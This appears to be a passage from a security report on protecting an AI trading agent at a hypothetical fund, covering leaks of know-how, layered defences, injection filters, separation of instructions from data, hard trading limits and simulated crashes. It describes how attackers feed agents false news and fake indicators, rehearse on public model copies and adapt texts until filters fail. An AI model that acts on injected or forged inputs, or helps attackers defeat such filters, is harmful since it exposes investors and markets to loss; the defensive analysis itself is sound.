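*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to protect techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor who learned two years' worth of them could do the same work with about an eighth of the computing.

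Know-how is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. It can leak through a conference talk or a glimpse of a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors, and the people they consulted rated human ones, including careless conversation, as highly feasible even for weak attackers. In 2024, for example, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. An employee may already have legitimate access to everything they take, so a cap on outgoing data or a stolen-password alarm may not stop or reveal the theft.

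The main defence they propose is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it. Their five levels build on the levels for protecting model weights. They suggest that leading developers may already have most of the measures in the lowest two levels. The third adds formal rules on who may see what, programmes to detect disloyal staff, and separated networks. The top two can involve shielded rooms, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel. These measures would change how a company works and may require a government's help.

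The fund's strategy is its equivalent of know-how. An analyst who leaves for a competitor can reveal which signals made money and, just as usefully, which ones the fund gave up on after two years of work. The fund could separate the people who design signals from those who see the positions, but someone has to understand both to notice when the strategy is failing. In a fund with thirty employees, the people who need to understand both may be a large share of the staff.

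Positions and upcoming orders are easier to protect in one respect, because they go out of date. A list of last month's holdings may be nearly worthless, while knowing this afternoon's order can be worth $60,000, based on the earlier figures. The fund should therefore restrict access to live orders most tightly. The agent could also leak this information if an employee or an injected instruction gets it to repeat what it has read.

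### When the model is already public

The fund may not own a secret model. It could rent one from a company such as OpenAI, or download one with public weights. RAND considers it pointless to protect individual copies of a model once its weights are public, but the fund would still have other things to protect.

| Arrangement | Weights worth stealing from the fund | Other secrets at risk | How an attacker rehearses |
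|---|---|---|---|
| Rented model | None, since the supplier holds them | Instructions, memory, positions, and the account with the supplier | Rents the same model |
| Downloaded and unchanged | None | Instructions, memory and positions | Downloads the same model |
| Downloaded, then fine-tuned | The changes | The same, plus the records used for fine-tuning | Steals the changes, or makes do with the public version |
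| Trained privately | All of them | The same, plus know-how | Steals the weights or distils the model |

A model's size makes it slow to steal, but fine-tuning weakens this protection. Many developers store the changes in a separate file, called an adapter, that is far smaller than the model. Under a cap of 100 megabytes a day, a thief could copy a 200-megabyte adapter in two days, compared with 2,000 days for the full weights. The thief could then download the public model and add the adapter to get the fund's version. The fund would need to limit who can read the adapter, as it does with its instructions.

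A fund that uses a public model has less for an attacker to steal, mainly because the attacker already has the model. Rehearsing an attack is also cheap. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so testing 200 drafts of 2,000 tokens each would have cost less than $2.

The attacker would still lack the fund's instructions, memory and positions, which affect the result. In Wang and Saxena's tests, fake indicators worked far better when the agent had planned to do nothing than when it was about to buy. An attacker who doesn't know the agent's plans will sometimes rehearse under the wrong conditions. If the fund suspects that someone has stolen its instructions, it can make the stolen copy less useful by rewriting them.

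Keeping the model's name secret helps a little, because models react differently to the same hoax. But an attacker can try fake reports on every likely model and choose one that works on all of them, as the fake Emulex press release did in Wang and Saxena's tests.

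## Layered defence and when layers fail together

An attacker who has rehearsed on a copy of the model knows which false reports it tends to accept, so the fund needs protections other than the model's judgement. Layered defence, also called defence in depth, means arranging several protections so that an attack must get past more than one.

A second layer of defence adds protection against an attacker only if it stops attacks that the first one misses. If the fund runs every news item through two copies of the same filter, the second copy passes everything the first one passed. It is useful if the first copy crashes, but it doesn't stop any more attacks. Two products from different companies can be nearly as alike if both companies trained them on the same known attacks.

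### Six layers around one trade

The fund could place protections at six points between a news report and a payment.

| Layer | How the fund might use it | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified sources | Large trades need evidence from a signed or official channel | A stranger's post | A false report from a hacked official account |
| Input filter | Software deletes hidden text and flags commands addressed to the model | Crude prompt injections | A plausible false story |
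| Separation of instructions from data | The model that reads news cannot place orders or request payments | A post that tells the agent to pay someone | A false fact that the agent has reason to act on |
| Restricted tools | The order tool accepts only shares on an approved list | Purchases of an accomplice's thinly traded shares | A bad trade in an approved share |
| Second reviewer | A person or another model checks the decision before the order goes out | A sale that rests on one weak report | Evidence that misleads the reviewer too |
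| Restricted credentials | The order tool's password cannot release money or change software | A thief who has that one password | An administrator who can reset every password |

An attack rarely has to get past all six layers. Suppose someone hacks the manufacturer's news page and announces that its largest customer has left. The source is genuine, the text contains no command, the shares are on the approved list and nobody needs a stolen password. Only the reviewer could stop this attack. An intruder who has the order tool's password skips the first three layers, and also the reviewer if the review happens before the order reaches the tool. The fund should count its layers separately for each attack it worries about.

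### The arithmetic of a shared weakness

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, so that getting past one layer makes an attack no more likely to get past the next, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several layers at once. Suppose that half of each layer's misses come from such a cause, which has a 5% chance of affecting any given attack and defeats all three layers when it does. Each layer still misses 10% overall. When the shared cause is absent, each layer must therefore miss a share *r* of attacks, where

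0.05 + 0.95 × *r* = 0.10

which makes *r* about 5.3%. The share of attacks that gets past all three layers is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%

This is fifty times the figure for independent layers. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce it to 5.00%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce it to about 2.5%. The fund would therefore gain far more by finding what its layers have in common than by adding another one. Testing the layers one at a time wouldn't reveal a shared weakness, because each would miss 10% of attacks whether or not they had one.

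The difference matters even more against an attacker who keeps trying. If the attempts are unrelated, the attacker needs 693 of them for an even chance of getting past the independent layers, but only 14 when the layers share the weakness. An attacker who identifies the weakness can use it every time.

#### Where shared causes come from

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the trading agent will tend to accept the same false reports, and an attacker can test an attack on both at once. Using a model from another company can help, but the fake Emulex press release led models from three companies to sell everything.

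Different models can also fail together if they all rely on one compromised source, like the server in Yan and colleagues' test. A human reviewer who sees only the agent's summary of the news has the same problem. The reviewer needs evidence that reached the fund by another route, such as a phone call to the manufacturer.

An administrator's account can also make several layers fail together. If one login can edit the filter's rules, the reviewer's instructions and the order tool's approved list, whoever steals it can switch off all three layers in a few minutes. The fund can give each layer its own administrator and require two people for any change to a layer.

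Mao and colleagues propose layers that include hardened instructions, payment authorisation, checks on tools, proof of identity and market-wide safeguards. They also ask whether a failure in one part can cause harm in another, which suggests a way to find shared causes. The fund can list everything each layer depends on, such as a model, feed, supplier or login, and look for entries that appear under more than one layer.

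### More models, arranged differently

Wang and Saxena tested whether a better model, or several models working together, would give a fund the missing protection against false news.

Five strong attacks were replayed on GPT-4o, a larger model than the agent's usual GPT-4o-mini, and their average success rate fell from 65% to 44%. Fake indicators and staged agreement stopped working, but attacks using invented facts still succeeded 93% of the time. GPT-4o could compare the fake indicators with the real ones, but it had no source against which to check an invented fact, such as the arrest of the chief executive.

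GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, did no better overall than GPT-4o. Invented facts succeeded less often against it, 43% of the time, but it acted on the fake indicators 60% of the time, even though the real ones were available to it. The tests covered only five stocks with three repetitions each, so the results for each kind of attack are rough.

Wang and Saxena then divided the work among several agents in three ways, always ending with the same trading instructions:

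- **Linear:** a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader.
- **Star:** three analysts study the company's finances, its price chart and the mood of the news. An aggregator combines their reports and passes a summary to the trader.
- **Debate:** three analysts form separate opinions and discuss them for two rounds. The trader then reads the whole discussion.

The experiment tested one example of each kind of false information on eight stocks, five times each. This table shows how often the attack changed the action taken.

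| False content | Single agent | Linear | Star | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Fake indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Staged agreement | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Selective evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

The false story appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run under all three arrangements, so the star worked even though it did not keep the story out. Wang and Saxena explain that the aggregator compares the claim with the other analysts' reports and the real indicators, so the trader reads a hedged assessment instead of the raw story. In the debate, the analysts repeat the story to each other until it looks like a consensus, and the trader acts because three analysts agree.

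The aggregator's rewriting may matter as much as its comparison of parallel analysts. Hedged wording alone made invented facts much less effective against a single agent, and an aggregator's summary is likely to hedge. Rewriting would also explain why the linear arrangement, which has no parallel analysts to compare, reduced the effectiveness of invented facts to the same 12%. The experiment didn't separate the effects of rewriting and comparison.

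Taking a vote would not have rescued the debate either. If each of three independent analysts believes a false story 75% of the time, the chance that at least two of them believe it is

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 84%

A majority is more reliable than one analyst only when each analyst is right more often than wrong.

#### What 9% leaves open

The star might have resisted the attacks by trading less. To check this, Wang and Saxena compared each arrangement's decisions under attack with its own decisions on ordinary news, instead of with the single agent's. Measured this way, the star's rate barely changed, at 9.5%, while the debate's rose to 84%. But without an attack, the single agent and the star each traded only one of the eight stocks, so the check could have missed a small difference in willingness to trade.

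A more serious gap is that nobody tested the star on a true report of an arrest. Like a text filter, the aggregator can't distinguish a true report from a careful forgery by the words alone, so it may well hedge in both cases. The fund would then avoid being fooled by forgeries but would also be slow to act on real news, and the 9% figure doesn't measure that delay. Wang and Saxena recommend judging any defence by its attack success rate at a fixed rate of false alarms on realistic news.

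The star's analysts also share one news feed, so they are not independent. The attacks were fixed texts, and even without tuning them to defeat the star, an attacker who chose selective evidence from the list would have succeeded 20% of the time. Na and colleagues attacked four ways of connecting the roles in their own trading system and concluded that none was inherently robust. The fund has good reason to prefer a star to a debate, but it shouldn't use the 9% figure in its own risk calculations.

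### Filters against attackers who adapt

Researchers have gone much further in adapting attacks to defences against prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks for each of 12 published defences. Most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

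The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks. An adaptive attacker writes several texts, observes how close each comes to working, and revises the best ones. Two defences that rely on wording, by marking or repeating the trusted instructions, let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a standard list but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. More than 500 people took part in a competition to break the defences. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

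Filters did only slightly better. The adapted attacks beat three of the four tested filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also found that combining filters didn't solve the problem. Three of the four filters were small language models trained in much the same way on examples of harmless text and known attacks. That similar training is a shared cause of the kind in the arithmetic above. Many successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to block them would also have blocked many real ones.

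The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because the automated search had access to the filter's confidence score after each attempt, and the fund would never show that score to an outsider. But someone who knows which filter the fund uses may be able to run a copy of it and see the score.

Attackers can use text that looks ordinary. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) and similar work distinguish two kinds of attack method. The first searches for a string of characters, which a filter can spot because nobody writes that way. The second uses another language model to write the text. The paper describes this second kind as producing ordinary conversation without access to the target model's internals.

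Filters are still worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. But they can also remove content the agent needs, such as a bill it has to pay. In one set of tests in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an agent using GPT-4o completed 78% of its banking tasks while under attack, but only 34% with a detection filter.

A filter made of ordinary software held up much better in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested nine defences against more than 20,000 attacks. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model, revising its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but the software filter, which checked each answer before sending it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Software can search an answer for a known secret more easily than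 it can detect whether selling 200,000 shares is a mistake, so the result applies better to the fund's passwords and account numbers than to its trades.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

A more ambitious approach is to treat all outside text as potentially malicious and limit what it can influence, rather than try to recognise malicious text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the basic pattern, which uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads that text and only returns values.

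Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a version of this at Microsoft called FIDES. In the fund, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Software labels each item as trusted or untrusted when it arrives. Anything derived partly from untrusted data also counts as untrusted.
2. The planning model sees the name of an untrusted news item, such as "news item 4", but not its contents.
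3. If the planner needs something from the item, it asks the quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers. For example, it can ask whether the manufacturer has lost a major customer, and allow only yes or no.
4. Before any important action, ordinary software checks the labels against the fund's rules and blocks the action if they forbid it.

A post with instructions for the agent to send money to a stranger never reaches the model that can request payments. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on.

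The protection made the agent less useful. The basic agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks when nobody was attacking it, and FIDES with its rules on completed 52.5%. On messaging tasks the figure fell from 93.3% to 47.6%. The loss was large partly because 44% of the banking tasks required the agent to read something before it could know what to do next, which the separation makes difficult. A better model should reduce the loss. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over a basic agent under the same rules grew from 8% to 16%.

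Trading on news is almost entirely this kind of task. If the fund forbids untrusted news from influencing an order, the agent can't trade on news. If the fund allows the yes-or-no answer through, a false story can still produce a "yes" and cause the agent to sell. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that systems often relax their guarantees in this way to remain usable, and that reviewers should examine those relaxations most closely. The separation still limits what an attacker can do. Someone who controls one yes-or-no answer can trigger the sale the fund had already planned for a "yes", but can't choose a different share or request a payment.

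Newer designs recover more of the lost usefulness but do not remove this limit. In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), an agent can create a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted text. The system discards the copy after it returns an answer from a fixed list. When a rule blocks an action, the software lists legitimate ways to proceed, such as getting approval for that one action. In 1,320 protected test runs, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of its tasks. But Kravchenko and colleagues note that a misled copy can still choose a false answer from the list. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) likewise reports that, for agents that operate a computer, separation can guarantee the planned sequence of actions but not necessarily the truth of the data those actions use.

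*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a less rigid arrangement, in which one agent explores untrusted material and sends short hints to another that acts. Allowing longer hints makes the system more useful but less secure, so the fund could choose its own balance. The design has no formal guarantee, and a stronger attack might defeat it.

For the fund, separation is most valuable around payments. An investor's bank details shouldn't depend on anything in a news feed, so the fund can block that influence completely and lose nothing. For trades, it needs other layers as well. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 274 papers on AI agents and security, similarly found that no single type of defence did well on all of robustness, cost, coverage and ability to scale, and that stronger protection consistently took more time and computing.

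### One hole or a whole chain

Security engineers often say that an attacker needs to find only one hole while a defender has to close them all. Some arithmetic supports this. If there are 20 separate ways into the fund and each has a 2% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

But getting in is rarely the end of the job. Shahriar and colleagues divide an intrusion into seven stages: researching the target, scanning it, finding a weakness, exploiting it, extending the access, keeping it, and taking something out. Suppose the fund has only a 20% chance of noticing the intruder at each stage. If those chances are independent, the intruder completes all seven unseen with probability

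0.8⁷ ≈ 21%

From this side, the intruder has to avoid every mistake and the defender needs to notice only one.

Like the earlier calculation, this one assumes that each stage detects intruders independently, but an intruder who logs in as a real engineer may look normal at every stage. If stolen logins make half of all intruders undetectable at every stage, at least half will succeed however many stages there are. Detection also doesn't always stop an attack. The attackers came back after Binance replaced the first infected computer.

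How well the saying holds therefore depends on the attack. Someone who plants a false story only has to write it, post it and wait. The fund can't notice anything until the story arrives in its feed, and then has perhaps a few seconds to do so, so the saying is close to true. Someone who wants to empty the fund's accounts has to get through its computers, software and signing service, probably over weeks, which gives the fund many more chances to interrupt them. Layers that only delay this intruder are still useful, because each delay gives the fund more time to notice.

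### Which side is gaining

AI tools could change this balance by making attacks cheaper or by making intruders easier to find. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared the two uses by giving AI models hacking puzzles to solve and recorded break-ins to investigate. Raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per puzzle increased the success rate of one model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, from 76.1% to 86.4%. Doubling its limit for investigations, from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

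The best investigator, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 93.9% within the lower spending limit, so the results don't show that money helps only attackers. It also made far fewer searches than DeepSeek, and knowing where to search mattered more than searching longer. The break-in records have been public for years, and some models could answer many of the questions without opening the records, so the investigation scores are probably too high. Claude Fable 5 refused every hacking puzzle, so its attack score doesn't measure how well it could have solved them. DeepSeek refused none, so an attacker blocked by one company's safeguards can use another company's model.

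Attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, according to Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that an attack gives a clear signal when it works, which suits automated tools, while defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a defender's mistake can shut down the system they are protecting, so a person has to approve many defensive actions. This problem is acute for the fund, because an automated defence that wrongly cuts off its broker could be as costly as an attack.

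In September, software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Those attacks exploited only familiar kinds of weakness, but did so faster and at lower cost.

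A week later, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install urgent fixes within hours. Two AI models had solved the hardest test network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The testers hadn't planted a flaw in the network for the models to find.

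Defenders are gaining abilities too. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes AI tools that find flaws in source code and sort through large amounts of network data. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also covers automated repair and response. But GAO's report describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services to break into devices with stolen passwords. The owners had made this easier by not requiring a second proof of identity. Attackers seem to be gaining faster at the moment, mainly against organisations that have left ordinary weaknesses open. The fund can fix many such weaknesses without AI.

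If attackers and defenders have comparable tools, the fund might still not be equally safe from every attacker. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, suggests that the advantage would then move to areas where people still add something that AI can't, including insider threats. Four of the fund's six layers check what the agent reads or decides, so they offer little protection against an employee who has permission to change the layers.

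## Limits and halts that work without the model

An attacker can influence filters and reviewing models through the text they assess. A hard limit is a restriction that ordinary software enforces outside the model and that the model cannot change. If the order tool rejects any order above $5 million, it compares two numbers, so the wording of a news story does not affect the result.

The fund's last layer should work without the model because a deceived model gives no sign that anything is wrong and, as Wang and Saxena point out, breaks none of its own rules. If asked to check its decision, the model would rely on the same false evidence. Writing a limit into the agent's instructions, such as never putting more than 2% of the fund into one new position, doesn't help much either. The model still has to apply the limit, and a false account balance can make it do so wrongly.

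### What each limit stops

| Limit | Example in the fund | Attacks it survives | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order cap | The order tool rejects any order above $5 million | False news, injected instructions, false memories and backdoors, because the reason for the order doesn't matter | Many smaller orders |
| Loss limit | Trading stops once the day's losses reach a set amount | A run of bad trades, whatever caused them | A loss that appears all at once, such as an overnight fall |
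| List of permitted recipients | The signing service pays only bank accounts that staff have verified | A false memory that directs a payment to a stranger | Bad trades, and payments to a dishonest recipient already on the list |
| Approval by a second person | Two people must approve any payment above $2 million | One stolen password or one dishonest employee | False evidence that convinces both people, or approval out of habit |
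| Halt without a model call | Software freezes orders when prices or order counts pass a threshold | A model that is deceived, slow or unavailable | An attack too quiet to reach the threshold |

An intruder who can rewrite the software behind any of these limits can disable it, so each limit needs its own administrator, for the reasons given about shared causes of failure. A limit also fails if it uses false numbers. When Yan and colleagues gave an agent a false balance of zero, the agent kept buying. A cap on its total position would have helped only if it used the broker's records. For this reason, Wang and Saxena recommend calculating loss limits from broker or exchange data.

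### Working out the loss

In Wang and Saxena's test with real prices, each piece of false good news led the agent to commit about 80% of the money it could spend. Suppose a false report has the same effect on the fund's agent, and the price then moves 5% against it. The fund loses

0.80 × $500 million × 0.05 = $20 million

Now suppose the order tool rejects any order above $5 million and halts the agent after ten orders in an hour, until a person restarts it. The most the fund can lose on the same price move is

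10 × $5 million × 0.05 = $2.5 million

The two limits remove seven-eighths of the loss without anyone detecting the attack. They cap the amount at stake at $50 million but don't cap the loss, so the fund would still lose $20 million if the price moved 40%. The 80% figure comes from a test account with $20,000, and an agent with $500 million may spread its money more widely.

These limits also slow down legitimate transactions. Tuesday's $8 million sale now takes two orders. If the fund needed to move $400 million within an hour, someone would have to restart the agent seven times.

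### Staying below the limits

An attacker who knows the limits can avoid triggering the halt by placing only nine orders an hour. Over a trading day of six and a half hours, that allows 58 orders worth $290 million in total, and a 5% move against the fund would cost it $14.5 million. The fund therefore needs a daily limit as well as an hourly one, and a cap on its total position in any one share.

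Theft can work the same way. Suppose payments below $100,000 need no second approval, and an insider has added a false supplier to the list of permitted recipients. Three payments of $90,000 a week come to about $14 million a year, and each one looks like an ordinary bill. The total is at most

(largest daily loss that triggers nothing) × (days until someone notices)

The fund can reduce both numbers. A monthly cap of $200,000 per recipient would limit this thief to $2.4 million a year, unless the insider added more false suppliers. Comparing every payment with a contract held by another department should expose the theft sooner.

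Attackers without inside knowledge have to find the limits by trial and error, and every refused order leaves a record. The fund should investigate repeated refusals even though the limits worked.

### When the halt does the damage

A false alarm can also be expensive. If a halt blocks the sale of $8 million of shares while the price falls 3%, the fund loses $240,000, which matches the upper estimate of the loss from selling because of a forgery. Someone who can trigger the halt can choose when the fund cannot sell, and bet against its shares beforehand.

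The halt should respond to prices and order counts, which are harder to manipulate than social media posts, although small trades may be enough to move the price of a thinly traded share. The fund also has to decide what the halt covers. If it blocks only purchases, the agent can still sell in a falling market, but a forged report could also trick it into selling. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the agent completely and keep a separate way for a person to place orders.

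### Four hundred agents in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena measured the benefits and drawbacks of such controls in their study of trading schemes. They had tested three models, Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini, with a false headline about an SEC investigation. They then simulated agents that bought and sold with the probabilities they had recorded for those models.

The simulated market trades one share for one hour. Its true value stays at $100, and its price *p* changes every second:

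*p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ + *λ*ₜ × (net orders) + noise

Here *λ* is the price change for each share bought or sold. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when the market becomes volatile. "Value traders" buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100, and sell when it is above. Each agent owns 300 shares, decides once every four minutes, and sells everything in one order. When the researchers timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, it took four minutes to reach a decision.

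They tried three shocks: the false headline, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, which imitates the crash of May 2010. They also tested three controls:

- **Fast halt:** software freezes new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within a minute by more than three times its normal variation.
- **Hard limits:** no agent may hold more than 300 shares, and an agent that has lost 3% of a full position must stop trading.
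- **Second source:** agents ignore a headline that no other source confirms.

The table shows how far the price fell below $100 at its lowest point, averaged over 50 runs, with agents that traded like DeepSeek.

| Agents and controls | False headline | 120,000 shares sold | 220,000 shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
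| 400 agents, fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, fast halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, all three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The false headline caused a fall of at least 5% in every run with 400 agents, whichever model the agents followed, but in only 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents.

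The 400 agents own 120,000 shares in total. One seller can sell that many over ten minutes and lower the price by only 2.6%, but the agents do more damage because they sell faster. A steady sale pushes the price down until value traders buy as quickly as the seller sells. At 200 shares a second, this happens when the price is 200/80 = $2.50 too low, close to the simulated result. The agents' orders arrive within four minutes, at up to 500 shares a second, which gives 500/80 = $6.25. The actual fall was larger, probably because the orders came in clusters and the market thinned as the price fell.

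The models differed more when there was no headline. DeepSeek agents, which sold as prices dropped, deepened the 2010-sized crash the most. Gemini agents, which did some buying as prices fell, deepened it only to 10.8%. Luna agents never traded on prices alone and had no effect on the crash.

#### Why the exchange's pause didn't start

American exchanges already pause trading in large stocks under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulation, the rule keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

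The pause started in none of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. In the 2010-sized crash, the pause started about twice per run, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to 12.9%.

#### What the controls cost

Together, the fast halt and the hard limits removed the agents' effect on both price shocks and nearly all of their effect after the headline. When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss, which *sells* an agent's shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and those agents' sales pushed still more past theirs. A stop-loss is less dangerous for one fund in a heavily traded share, but the fund can't know how many other agents use the same threshold.

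False alarms were common for some models. In an hour with no shock, the fast halt froze DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each halt lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents were frozen for about 24 minutes of a normal hour. Raising the threshold from three times the normal variation to five cut the average number of halts to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With the higher threshold and the hard limits both on, the fall in each shock stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents.

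Wang and Saxena also tested true bad news that lowered the share's real value by 8%. Without controls, the agents oversold, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 points behind investors who kept their shares. With the fast halt and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the share's new value. This is good evidence that halts need not trap investors. But every agent in the test had the controls, and the fund cannot count on its rivals halting at the same time.

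#### How much the simulation assumes

Every agent owns the same share, and value traders always know what that share is worth. The agents also decide on the same schedule. When each one decided at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of headline runs, down from 100%, but 600 agents crashed it in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. The recorded probabilities seem to be a fair substitute for real models, because 200 agents crashed the market in 9 of 10 runs when Luna made the decisions live, the same rate as with the recorded probabilities.

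Having DeepSeek agents decide faster, once every minute, deepened the 2010-sized crash to 35.9%, but the fast halt and hard limits still reduced it to 9.2%.

In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash. Wang and Saxena compare this number with 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, but the simulated agents hold much more money. Each has $30,000 in one stock, while the average Robinhood account has about $1,700 in total. It would take about 26,000 average accounts, fully invested in the same stock, to match the 1,500 agents, so retail agents probably can't cause this crash yet. But the fund's $8 million position is two-thirds as much as all 400 agents held together in the original market, and a single false report could make the fund's one agent sell all of it.

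### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Ordinary trading software has caused large losses without any deception. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital began trading with new code that it had installed incorrectly. The error activated a defective function that Knight had left in its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. The SEC (2013) found that the router sent over 4 million orders within 45 minutes while trying to fill 212.

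By the time Knight stopped, it had bought a net $3.5 billion or so of 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others short, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading.

Knight traded 397 million shares in orders that averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the total would have worked, but a cap on the size of each order would have stopped very little. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight had a tool that monitored its overall risk but had not linked it to order entry. The router therefore kept sending orders while engineers looked for the fault.

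The SEC had adopted a rule against this in 2010, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5 in the Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). It requires a broker to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", and the broker's chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

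The rule covers orders from both people and programs, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), so it applies when the fund's agent sends an order through its broker. Because the broker's threshold is outside the fund's own systems, an intruder who controls every server at the fund still cannot raise it.

However, the rule's financial limits exist to protect the broker. The broker chooses the threshold using its own business judgement, and may set it far above $5 million because selling shares the fund already owns creates little risk for the broker. The rule doesn't cover futures contracts or payments from the fund's bank account. The fund should ask its broker for lower limits and also maintain its own.

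Limits can also weaken over time. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which supervises American brokers, describes firms that set thresholds at unreasonable levels or failed to reverse temporary increases. If the fund raised its order cap to $20 million for one large trade and forgot to lower it, the loss in the earlier calculation would grow from $2.5 million to $10 million.

The market access rule remains in place. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing a different rule, which requires trading venues to avoid executing orders at worse prices than other venues display. The SEC took comments until 17 August, according to its notice, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) notes that the proposal includes conforming amendments to the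 market access rule. These match the rule's wording to the change elsewhere, so they should leave the broker's duty to set limits intact. FINRA's 2026 oversight report still tells firms to maintain pre-trade controls and document any changes during the day, according to ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*.

European rules go further in one respect by requiring algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Builders of AI agents have been slower to add such controls. Wang and Saxena found no stop-loss or position limit outside the model in any of the seven code releases they examined. They also cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of American banks lacked either a switch to shut down their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures.

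### When a person's approval means something

Human approval is well suited to a $3 million withdrawal because such requests are rare and an hour's delay does almost no harm. The approver can also phone the investor, on a number that the agent cannot change, to get evidence from outside the system.

Approving trades is harder because the price can move while the reviewer is checking. The false AP report caused its damage within three minutes. Wang and Saxena observe that a supervised trading desk at least had those three minutes to question the report, whereas an agent can take a position without anyone looking.

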